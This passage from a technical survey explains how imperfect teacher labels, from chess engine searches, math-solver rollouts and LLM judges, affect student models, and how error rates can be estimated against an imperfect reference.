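All four students attempted the same 1,000 puzzles, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The last column rises slightly, but it compares each student with test labels made at that student's own search time. The rise may only mean that labels from longer searches are easier to predict.

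Ten times as much computing per label therefore brought no measurable improvement on puzzles, and it may have been better used to label more positions. Labelling 1 million games at 0.5 seconds per label takes about 9,300 days of engine time, and labelling all 10 million at 0.05 seconds took about 8,900. A student trained on the larger set solved 88.9% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one of the same size trained on the smaller set. The student with more data also trained for longer, with different settings, and was tested on more puzzles, so the extra positions may not explain the whole difference.

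In another comparison, Ruoss and colleagues used the same games but labelled either every legal move or each position once. Labelling every move gave about 30 times as many labels and produced a player 235 rating points stronger. The advantage disappeared when both students had the same number of labels. The variety of positions also mattered: a student trained equally often on every distinct position solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 49.9% for one trained on each position as often as it occurs in real games, where popular openings are repeated many times.

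The search-time test has two limits. The smallest student was nearly 700 rating points below its reference even after training on the full data set, so it may have been unable to use finer labels that might help a larger student. Puzzles mostly test tactics, so they would not show whether longer searches correct a misjudged fortress.

Later networks suggest that students of this size can improve without longer searches. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, a transformer from the Leela project with a design adapted to chess, outperformed their students at a similar size while using less computation. In their tournament, an older Leela network that chose moves by its value output, without search, scored 2418. These networks also learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

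### Errors introduced by the labelling procedure

The way a developer runs a search and records its result can add systematic errors. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all these mates as a win percentage of 100%, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five had the same label. They also sorted win percentages into 128 equal bins. On the Lichess curve, every score above about +13 pawns falls into the top bin.

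In overwhelmingly winning positions, the labels therefore did not favor the quickest win. The student sometimes switched between winning plans and could end up drawing or even losing. Guid's Rybka had the same problem with king and rook against king. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%, so the student no longer played without search in those positions. A developer could instead reserve a range of labels for forced mates and give quicker mates higher values.

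The order of the searches also affected the labels, because Ruoss and colleagues did not clear Stockfish's cache (the hash table) between the moves of a position. Later searches could use work done by earlier ones, so the first moves received less accurate scores, though not ones that were too low or too high on average. If the procedure always goes through the moves in the same order, the least accurate labels will keep falling on the same kinds of move.

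Giving every move equal time also has a drawback. A position has about 30 legal moves, so 50 milliseconds for each adds up to about 1.5 seconds. Stockfish was 224 rating points weaker when it divided its time this way than when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position. In a single search, it can abandon bad moves early and spend most of its time on good ones. Searching each move separately gives the developer about 30 labels instead of one, but the best moves, whose labels matter most for play, get less time than they would in a single search.

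The 50-millisecond limit also let the search depth vary between positions, which mixes scores that are not strictly comparable, as in Guid's experiments. The student's input was only the current position, which is not enough to determine whether a move would cause a draw by threefold repetition. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check that set such moves to 50%.

### How Stockfish's developers make labels

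Stockfish mostly uses its network to score positions after quiescence search has played out the captures. Its developers therefore leave many unstable positions out of the training data. Suppose White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's. White is a queen ahead on the board, but the correct label is close to equal. To predict that label, the network would have to learn to account for the recapture, which the search already does.

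An early labelling script in the forum thread *Pytorch NNUE training* searched to depth 5 and had an option to keep only quiet positions. Later filters ran a separate search. For the Stockfish update described in *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*, Xu (2022) searched about half of an existing data set to depth 6 and removed every position where either of the two best moves was a capture. The update also added about 9.5 billion positions from Leela's games, with scores corrected by tablebases in endgames with few pieces.

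The next step suggests that choosing positions can matter as much as labelling them. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-60fa44e376d9.nnue* describes a network trained on the same data with more filtering. The developers left out the parts they had not yet filtered and skipped the first 28 plies of every game. The network gained about 5 rating points in local tests and passed both of Stockfish's standard match tests.

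Some data sets instead select positions where the static evaluation differs from the search score. In 2021, a contributor to *NNUE training set generation*, a thread started by Apostol, wrote that the best recent networks had trained partly on a "wrong" set made up of such positions. Their labels can correct the static evaluation. But the two scores can also differ because the search is wrong, so a set like this probably contains more of the search's errors than a random sample does.

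Stockfish's developers also combine the search score with the result of the game in which the position occurred. A setting called lambda (λ) controls the mixture. In simplified form,

target = λ × search win percentage + (1 − λ) × game result,

where a win for White counts as 100, a draw as 50 and a loss as 0. At λ = 1 the student learns only from the search, and at λ = 0, as *Stockfish NNUE style* (2020) explains, only from the result. In Xu's update, λ fell from 1 to 0.75 during training.

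Suppose the search gives drawn fortresses an average score of 80%, and every game played from them ends in a draw, which counts as 50%. With λ = 0.75, the average target is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5%, so blending cuts the systematic error from 30 points to 22.5. Only λ = 0 would remove the error entirely, but the targets would then contain no information from the search.

Game results have errors of their own. A single result depends on many later moves, so it is a noisy label for any one position. That noise averages out over many games, but positions from the same game share one result, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent results. Results also contain systematic errors if the players regularly mishandle some kind of position. For example, a difficult but winnable endgame will look drawn if they usually fail to win it. The records can also be faulty.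 In *Pytorch NNUE training*, Linscott reported that another developer had found a bug in the recorded results, which cast doubt on every training run with λ other than 1.

Blending seems to matter most when a developer trains each new network on labels made with the previous one. In the thread started by Apostol, the engine developer Connor McMonigle wrote that training on evaluations alone becomes unstable after a few rounds, while mixing in game results allows many more rounds.

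The source of the evaluations has changed too. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced in June 2021 that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish 14 combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish, and according to McMonigle, most of the labels came from Leela. Developers can also use the sources in sequence. Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726*, lists six training stages, starting with Stockfish searches of 5,000 nodes and moving to Leela data in the second.

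By the release of Stockfish 18 in January 2026, the developers could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The labels for Stockfish 19 all come from a single Leela network, so they are consistent but share that network's systematic errors.

Stockfish's centipawn scale can change between versions. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, reduced the constant that converts internal scores to centipawns from 385 to 304, so the same internal score now appears about 27% higher. A data set that combined old and new centipawn scores without converting them would give different labels to positions with the same internal score.

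### Reports that deeper labels made networks worse

Several engine developers have reported that deeper searches gave them weaker networks. In 2020, Linscott was working on a new training program for Stockfish's network and had been using 2 billion positions from games played at depth 5. When Linscott trained a network from scratch on 1 billion positions from games at depth 20, the result was "disastrous", far weaker than with depth 5. Linscott concluded that depth 20 was too deep for the network to learn from.

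Andrew Grant gave a similar account in *Games for Training NNUE?*, a forum thread by Schröder and Stanback (2023). Grant's best networks came from games with 40,000 nodes per move, and games with 80,000 produced weaker ones. When another developer asked whether the amounts of data were equal, Grant replied that the 80,000-node data seemed too accurate to train on, but did not say whether the amounts were equal.

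Both are brief forum posts about single projects, and neither describes a controlled comparison. Linscott's deep set was half the size of the shallow one. In both cases the deeper searches also chose the moves in the games, so they changed the positions as well as the labels. Stronger players make fewer blunders, so their games may contain fewer of the lopsided positions that a network has to score during a search.

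Another possible cause is the labels themselves. A score from depth 20 may depend on a tactic that the student cannot detect from the position, which makes the score noisy as a training label. But this kind of noise should mostly raise the number of labels needed, and would not normally make a network much worse when labels are plentiful.

ChessBench is a better test because Ruoss and colleagues varied the search time while keeping the source games the same. Longer searches neither helped nor clearly hurt. This suggests that much of the damage in the developers' reports came from the amount or kind of data, but ChessBench also used a much smaller range of search times and a different type of student, which could also explain the contrast.

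John Stanback uses separate searches to select and label positions for the engine Wasp. He takes about a tenth of the positions from fast games, runs a 4-ply search on each, and saves the quiet position at the end of the best line. He then runs a 35,000-node search to label it. With this method, a developer can change the labelling budget without changing the positions.

### Search budgets in self-play training

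Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured what search adds and what a student loses. Braun's program followed DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting with random weights and learning from its own games. Like Leela, it uses Monte Carlo tree search. The network learns to predict what share of the search's visits each move received and how the game ended. Training took 2.5 days on eight graphics processors.

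The finished network played Stockfish 13 with five search budgets.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each tenfold increase in the search budget added less than the one before. At the two largest budgets, several searches also ran in parallel, which can slightly weaken play, so the table does not show the effect of search depth alone.

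Braun used 300 to 600 searches per move for training. At 600, the search chose the same move as a 10,000-search version in 72.4% of positions, so more searching would still have changed many of the labels. Larger budgets would have produced better labels but fewer games. Braun did not establish the best balance and lists deeper training searches among the next things to test.

Braun also tried varying the search budget by predicting which positions needed more search. With about the same average amount of search, the new labels were closer to those of a deep search, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 rating points weaker. More than a third of positions had received only about 36% of the normal budget, and almost 9% had received an eighth. Braun suggests that these short searches mostly repeated what the network already predicted, so their labels taught it little, even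 though they were accurate for positions that were easy to label.

In an earlier version of the program, a labelling shortcut did lasting damage. Braun had reduced the search in long endgames and left those positions out of the main training data. The network then often failed to finish winning endgames within the limit on game length. The program labelled these unfinished games with the score of a search that used little compute. These poor labels made the network worse at finishing games, which produced more poor labels. During the worst period, 27% to 32% of games reached the limit, and 36% to 38% of new training positions got their labels from these games.

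Braun restored the endgame positions and had the program run a full search wherever it cut a game off. The network recovered, but other things changed at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each change helped.

Resignation creates a similar risk, because the program may give up a game that it could have drawn. Braun had the program play a fifth of its games to the end without resigning and count how often resigning would have been a mistake. The program resigned other games only when the estimated error rate, with an allowance for chance, was at most 2.5%. A developer can check other shortcuts the same way.

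Finally, Braun trained a student with 13.4 times fewer parameters than the full network on 20 million positions from the finished program's training data. With 10,000 searches per move, the student reached 2,697, against 3,114 for the full network. With 100,000, it reached 2,873, against 3,251, and did no better than the full network did with 1,000. Some of the loss is due to the student's smaller size rather than to learning from another program's labels.

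In an earlier test with a different student, increasing the training set from 1 million to 6 million positions mattered more than modest changes in the student's size. More search did not reliably make up for what the students had failed to learn. This student trailed its teacher by 176 points when both used 25 searches per move, and by 258 when both used 250.

### Checklist for making labels

Agreement with held-out labels will reveal few of these faults, so the developer has to look for other signs.

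| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Search budget | A classifier can predict from the position which verdicts a larger budget will reverse. |
| Number of labels | The student agrees with its training labels much more often than with new ones. |
| Test for comparing budgets | Scores improve only on labels made with each student's own budget, and not on puzzles, tablebase positions or games. |
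| Depth, node or time limit | Relabelling a sample at a fixed depth shifts the scores of endgames and middlegames by different amounts. |
| Labels for forced mates | The student reaches winning positions but wanders and draws. |
| Cache and order of moves | Clearing the cache or reversing the order changes the scores of the moves that came first. |
| Filter for unstable positions | The student does well on filtered test positions but makes the engine weaker in games. |
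| Blend with game results | Students trained with λ = 1 do well and all others do badly, which may point to faulty result records. |
| Labels for unfinished games | The share of games that reach the length limit keeps rising. |
| Different budgets for different positions | Labels get closer to those of a deep search while the trained player gets weaker. |
| Labels from several engine versions | Scores for the same positions differ by a roughly constant factor. |

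## Labelling reasoning steps with a limited number of attempts

Worked solutions to mathematics problems present the same labelling problem as chess positions. A process reward model is a student that reads a problem and part of a solution, then scores the latest step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows one scoring a solution to a word problem. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When 40% is done, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download has to begin again. The solution correctly counts 40 minutes for the first part and 20 for the restart, but then adds time for only the remaining 120 GB instead of all 200 GB. The model scored the early steps above 90 out of 100 and the mistaken one at 3.4. Developers use such scores to choose among several solutions or as rewards in training.

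Labels from human experts are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead has a language model, here called the solver, finish the solution N times from a given step. Its hard rule accepts the step if any attempt reaches the known answer. Its soft rule labels the step with the fraction of attempts that succeed, which is also the label that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes. With eight attempts per step, a ten-step solution can require 80 attempts.

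### A search limited in breadth

These attempts are a bounded search, an idea Wang and colleagues took from Monte Carlo tree search. In chess terms, the partial solution is a position and each possible next step is a move. The solver explores N of an enormous number of possible lines. The hard rule takes the best result among them, as if White made every move, and the soft rule takes the average, as Leela does.

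Unlike a chess engine, the solver follows every attempt to the end, where the known answer replaces the static evaluation. The budget therefore limits the number of attempts instead of their depth, so there is no depth limit beyond which the consequences of a mistake could go unseen. However, the search tests whether this solver can still reach the right answer after a step, while the label is supposed to record whether the step itself is correct.

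This leads to wrong rejections, where the step is correct but every attempt fails later on, and wrong acceptances, where the step is wrong but a later attempt repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from a student trained on such labels. The student gave only 40 points out of 100 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23, but 89 points to a step that treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime.

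### What a larger budget does to each error

If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

Suppose the solver succeeds in 10% of its attempts from a correct step in a hard problem, and repairs a wrong step in 20% of its attempts in an easier problem. The table shows how often the hard rule mislabels each step.

| Attempts | Correct step rejected | Wrong step accepted |
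|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | 19% | 97% |
| 32 | 3% | 99.9% |

Going from 8 attempts to 32 almost eliminates the rejection of correct steps, but it also means the wrong step is accepted almost every time. With 8 attempts, the wrong step is still rejected about one time in six.

A student that learns the majority label for each kind of step would learn that the first step is correct only if the budget is at least 7 attempts, and that the second is wrong only if the budget is at most 3, so no single budget works for both.

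Requiring more successes doesn't help either. A rule requiring 5 successes out of 32 would reject the correct step 79% of the time and accept the wrong one 80% of the time. The wrong step has the higher success rate, so any such threshold accepts it more often than the correct one. Soft labels have the same problem, because with more attempts they converge to 0.1 for the correct step and 0.2 for the wrong one.

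Experiments support this. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the hard rule was right for 86% of them with four attempts. Its accuracy fell with more attempts, which they attribute to the rule accepting wrong steps. The sample is small, but Xie and colleagues also found that labels from attempts differed considerably from human labels, whatever the number of attempts or the solver's ability.

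A stronger solver fails less often after a correct step, but it also repairs more mistakes. When Ding and colleagues compared solvers, the stronger Qwen model tended to miss the first mistake on problems it could easily solve.

### What students learn from these labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares students trained on labels from different sources, using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. A student has to find that step or report that the solution is correct. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a high score requires doing well on both.

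A student trained on 860,000 solutions labelled using a limited number of attempts scored 40.1. A student trained on the same solutions labelled by a language-model judge scored 46.5. A student trained on only 264,000 human-labelled solutions from the PRM800K data set scored 56.5.

The gap was wider on solutions that reach the right answer through a mistaken step, where wrong acceptances should do the most harm. The student trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the mistake in an average of 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the student trained on human labels.

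Another common test, best-of-8 selection, did not show this difference. In this test, the student scores eight solutions to a problem and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The student trained on attempts did slightly better than the one trained on human labels, with 65.9% correct answers against 64.9%. The test counts only final answers, so it gives no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Neither student did as well as taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

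### Keeping labels that two references agree on

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the attempts and the judge placed the first mistake at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a student trained on them did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

They then filtered 3 million solutions to 1.5 million and trained a student with 7 billion parameters. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge when asked to find the mistakes itself. In best-of-8 selection, the student chose a correct answer 67.6% of the time. Some of the improvement over the earlier students must come from the larger data set.

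Agreement filtering can remove both kinds of error, but only on steps where the judge does not make the same error. Suppose the attempts mislabel 20% of steps and the judge mislabels 10%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74% of steps, and 2.7% of those labels are wrong. If the judge's errors all fall on steps that the attempts also mislabel, they agree on 90% of steps, and 11% of those labels are wrong, which is slightly worse than the 10% from using the judge alone.

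### Adjusting for the solver's ability

SCAN does not need an outside judge. Ding and colleagues first have the solver attempt each problem from the beginning, and they call its success rate self-confidence. Wrong rejections were concentrated on problems with low self-confidence, where the solver usually fails whatever steps it is given, so SCAN leaves those problems out.

SCAN also changes some of the remaining labels. A solver's attempts often don't all start failing until a step or two after a mistake, because the solver can repair it at first. For the two steps before the first one where every attempt fails, SCAN therefore divides the success rate by the solver's self-confidence, which is its success rate from the beginning, and caps the result at 1. If the solver gets 40% of its attempts right from the beginning but only 20% after one of those steps, the label for that step is 0.5 instead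 of the 1 that the hard rule would give.

Ding and colleagues checked the method on ProcessBench, where the true first mistakes are known. The share of noisy labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the solver, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A student trained on 197,000 SCAN solutions scored 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for one trained on human labels.

The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, is a misleading measure of how much the cleaner labels help. The 19.9 is the score of the same base model when it was only prompted to find mistakes, without training as a process reward model. A fairer comparison trained two students on 100,000 solutions each, with added supervision from a stronger judge for both. The student with ordinary attempt labels scored 52.5, and the one with SCAN scored 60.8.

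SCAN mainly addresses wrong rejections, along with wrong acceptances just before a detected failure. It does not address mistakes in solutions that end with the right answer. If the solver has high self-confidence on the problem, SCAN saves computation by accepting every step of such a solution without checking it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these mistakes remain in the data.

### Discounting attempts that repair the step

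Xie and colleagues addressed wrong acceptances. They generated 128,000 solutions, with eight attempts per step, and had a language-model judge read each successful attempt. If the attempt succeeded by correcting the step under test, they counted it as a failure. In the example above, a repaired step would keep its positive label only if the judge missed a repair.

This raised the F1 of the step labels, measured against human labels, by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on the model that wrote the solutions. The student's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

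The second stage, noise-aware training, is meant to correct the wrong rejections that remain. Xie and colleagues train a student and compare its scores with the labels. Where a score and its label differ by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score and train again. Over three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the ProcessBench score rose to 57.4. Together, the two stages raised best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, almost the same as majority voting (75.8%).

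This stage can correct random errors, but a student that has learned a systematic error will reproduce the wrong labels, so the procedure will keep them.

### Using success counts to choose data

The hard rule treats one success in 16 the same as 16 in 16. Li and colleagues, who used this rule to label problems with images, found that accepted steps with very few successes were often wrong. But requiring more successes made the student worse: its F1 on VisualProcessBench, a set of visual problems with human step labels, fell from 65.1 with one required success to 63.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues saw the same decline when they raised their threshold. A stricter rule also rejects correct steps in hard problems.

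Li and colleagues therefore left the labels alone and used the counts to choose solutions. If p is the share of a solution's steps labelled correct and R is the average success rate of those steps, the solution's score is

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R.

The first factor favours solutions that contain both accepted and rejected steps, and the second favours accepted steps with many successes. A solution with 70% of its steps accepted and an average success rate of 60% scores 0.156. If every step is accepted and every attempt succeeds, the solution scores only 0.05, because it has no mistake for the student to learn from.

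Training on the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random 10% and 65.1 for the full data set. With a second base model, the top-scoring 10% gave 64.6, slightly below the 65.6 from the full data set. Choosing 25% of the data by success rate alone did worse than choosing 25% at random.

The counts can reveal a wrongly accepted step only if the solver rarely repairs such steps. A wrong step that the solver repairs nine times out of ten looks highly reliable, and a correct step in a hard problem looks doubtful. A later paper, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trains a student called BetaPRM to predict both the success rate and how far to trust that prediction. When BetaPRM chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard student. BetaPRM allows for chance variation in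 the counts, but it still predicts eventual success rather than whether the step is correct.

### Correct solutions to hard problems

Several of these students have a weakness that doesn't appear in the overall scores. The table shows their results on the part of ProcessBench taken from OlympiadBench, a collection of very difficult problems. All the students are Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters.

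| Source of the training labels | Correct solutions passed | First mistake found in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Attempts only (Xie and colleagues) | 60.1% | 12.6% |
| SCAN | 47.8% | 44.2% |
| Noise-aware training, both stages | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Judge only | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Agreement filtering | 85.5% | 55.7% |
| Human labels | 87.3% | 35.7% |

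On grade-school problems, each of these students accepts at least 90% of correct solutions. On the olympiad problems, SCAN and noise-aware training make students much better at finding mistakes, but those students still report a mistake in 40% to 52% of the correct solutions.

Each wrong rejection depends on a few unlucky attempts, but wrong rejections are most common on hard problems. A student can often recognise a hard problem from its text, so it can learn to distrust correct work on such problems. The difficulty of the task for a small model does not fully explain this distrust, because a student of the same size trained on human labels passed 87.3%, even though those labels covered only the easier MATH problems. However, that student learned from different solutions.

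### Labels without attempts

Some newer methods use no attempts. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a student only on whether each solution's final answer is right. They assume that a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are, and the student must learn to identify which step caused a failure. This removes the dependence on a solver, but solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning violate this assumption. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found that such cases are common, especially on harder problems.

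Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, have a strong language model find the first mistake directly. They tested three such judges on 100 solutions, half of them correct. The judges classified 86% to 91% of the 100 correctly when they worked from their own solutions to the problems, but 51% to 81% when the researchers gave them an incorrect solution as a guide.

That result also matters for methods that use attempts, because they depend on the known answer being right. When Ding and colleagues added some collections of synthetic problems, their student became much worse, and they suspect that many of the problems were unsolvable or had wrong answers. If the attempts and a judge both rely on the same wrong answer, they may well produce the same wrong label, which agreement filtering would keep.

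## What agreement with an erring reference says about the student's error

Some labels will be wrong no matter how a developer makes them. The easiest way to test the trained student is still to compare its answers with more labels from the same reference, which gives a rate of disagreement. To turn that into the student's error rate, the developer also needs to know how often the reference is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same case.

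### The disagreement identity

Suppose all verdicts are yes or no. Let s be the share of cases that the student gets wrong, r the share that the reference gets wrong, and b the share that both get wrong. With only two possible verdicts, student and reference disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The student alone is wrong on s − b of the cases and the reference alone on r − b, so

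disagreement = s + r − 2b.

Suppose the reference is wrong on 10% of cases and the student disagrees with it on 12%. Then the student's error rate is s = 2% + 2b, which depends only on b, the share of cases where both are wrong.

| Reference's errors that the student shares | b | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% |
| As many as independence predicts | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5% | 12% |
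| Four fifths | 8% | 18% |
| All | 10% | 22% |

All five students agree with the reference on 88% of cases and disagree on 12%. If the reference's error rate r is 10%, each student's error rate s lies between 2% and 22%, the difference and the sum of r and the disagreement rate. When each case has only two possible answers, s = 2% + 2b, where b is the share of cases that both the student and the reference get wrong. If their errors are independent, b is r × s, or 0.1s, and solving s = 2% + 0.2s gives 2.5%.

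Agreement with the reference equals the student's accuracy when the student shares exactly half of the reference's errors. Agreement understates accuracy if the student shares fewer and overstates it if the student shares more. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four cases, in which two classifiers each get two cases wrong, one of them in common. Agreement and accuracy are both 50%, so the estimate is exact even though the classifier serving as the reference does no better than chance.

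Even the 2.5% depends on what "independent" means. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for multiplying overall error rates when the errors are independent only among cases with the same true answer. Suppose half of all positions are winning, and both student and reference make mistakes only on those. The reference then misjudges 20% of the winning positions. If the student's mistakes there are independent of the reference's, the reference shares 20% of them rather than 10%, and the student's error is 3.3% rather than 2.5%.

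For scores, the matching formula uses squared errors. If the student's error on a position is x and the reference's is y, the gap between their scores is x − y, and

mean squared gap = mean of x² + mean of y² − 2 × mean of xy.

Suppose the reference's root-mean-square error is 10 points of win percentage and the root-mean-square gap between student and reference is 12. If the mean of xy, the product of the student's and reference's errors, is zero, the student's error is √(144 − 100), or 6.6 points. If the student reproduces half of each of the reference's errors and adds unrelated errors of its own, its error is 12 points. If it reproduces them in full and adds unrelated errors, its error is 15.6 points. The outer bounds are again 2 and 22, but a student reaches 22 only by exaggerating the reference's errors. The mean of xy can differ from zero even when the errors are unrelated, because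 both sets may be too high on average. If student and reference both overrate White by 5 points on average and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the mean of xy is 25 and the student's error is 9.7 points instead of 6.6.

### Why independence is the wrong default

A student trained on the reference is rewarded for matching the reference's errors, and in the experiments with jets and factual questions, students learned their own reference's mistakes. The student and reference also see the same input, so missing information can cause errors in both.

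Dentistry provides an example. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 33 of them, the answer treated as correct was a person's reading of the same image given to the system. In a study of human jaws that researchers also examined under the microscope, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the diseased roots, and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. When an X-ray doesn't show a lesion, neither the dentist nor the system can see it, and the comparison counts their shared miss as agreement.

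Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate how much disease a system with a reported sensitivity of 90% would detect if it simply reproduced the dentists' labels. It would flag nine tenths of the 27% of diseased roots that the dentists detect and, at its usual false-alarm rate, about 2% of those they miss. Together, these make up about 26% of all diseased roots. They call this a scenario and not a correction, since a real system might detect signs that dentists overlook. One commercial product line detected 92.3% of lesions when compared with readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% when compared with three-dimensional scans, although the two studies also differed in size, patients and design.

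Even a moderate correlation between a test's errors and those of its reference can distort the test's measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which the reference test detects half of all infections and never gives a false alarm. A new test that detects 80% of infections also scores 80% against this reference if the two tests' errors are independent, but it scores 96% if their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4. According to Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, when two tests are each right 80% of the time and their errors are moderately correlated, the measured sensitivity is too low if the disease is rare and too high if it is common.

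Shared errors can also reverse a comparison between students. Suppose student A copies four fifths of the reference's errors and is wrong on 18% of cases, while student B learned from another source and is wrong on 10%, independently of the reference. A disagrees with the reference on 12% of cases and B on 18%, so A looks better. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. Comparing two students trained on the same labels is safer if they copy the reference's errors to a similar extent.

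### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

If the reference's error rates are known, a simple formula can estimate the true share of "yes" cases from the share that the reference labels "yes". The formula uses the reference's sensitivity, which is the share of true "yes" cases it labels "yes", and its specificity, which is the share of true "no" cases it labels "no". Rogan and Gladen gave this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill.

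Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge accepts a share

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it accepts 60% of a model's answers, the model's corrected accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. The judge's acceptance rate overstates accuracy for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for models above that. The judge should never accept fewer than 30% of a large set of answers, since it accepts that many even when all are wrong. If it accepted 20%, the formula would give −17%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey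 testing* treats such impossible results as a sign that the assumed rates do not fit the data.

The rates are estimated from cases with known answers, which makes the correction less precise than it looks. If the developer measures them on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the formulas of Lee and colleagues put the 95% interval around that 50% at roughly 41% to 59%, however many answers the judge grades. Using 200 human labels to measure the model's accuracy directly would give a narrower interval, about 43% to 57%. For a model that is right half the time, a judge equally reliable on correct and wrong answers has to be right about 85% of the time before the correction is more precise than direct measurement. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, and none was reliable enough for the correction to be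 more precise, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

The correction still works if the new answers are better or worse overall than those used to measure the judge, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers stay the same. Those rates can shift when the mix of cases changes and the judge is less accurate on some kinds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups cases by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group, within plausible ranges. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested.

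The formula estimates the share of "yes" cases in a set without identifying them, and it gives a student's error only under a further assumption. In the earlier example, the student agrees with its reference on 88% of cases. If we treat the reference as a judge of whether the student's verdicts are right, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the formula gives the student an accuracy of (0.88 − 0.10)/0.80 = 97.5%. This corresponds to the 2.5% error from the independence calculation.

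If the student in fact copies half of the reference's errors, its true error is 12%. The reference then contradicts the student on only 7 of the 12 percentage points of wrong verdicts, so its specificity as a judge of this student is 58%, while its sensitivity is 94%. The formula gives the right answer with these rates, but the developer can't calculate the rates without already knowing the student's mistakes. Medical correction methods have the same weakness. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every method tested did poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were dependent.

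### Estimating error rates without the truth

Several judges can reveal their error rates without any correct answers if their errors are independent. In the simplest case, each judge is equally likely to be wrong on "yes" and "no" cases. If judges 1 and 2 have error rates e₁ and e₂, the identity gives

1 − 2 × disagreement = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Write A₁₂ for the left-hand side, and A₁₃ and A₂₃ for the other two pairs. Three judges then give three equations for three unknowns, with the solution

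(1 − 2e₁)² = A₁₂ × A₁₃ / A₂₃

and likewise for the other judges. The table applies this to a reference, its student and an outside judge whose errors are independent of both.

| Judge | True error | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if the student shares half of the reference's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Student | 12% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Outside judge | 20% | 20% | 23.2% |

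When the student copies the reference, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are accurate and attributes their disagreement with the outside judge to errors by the judge.

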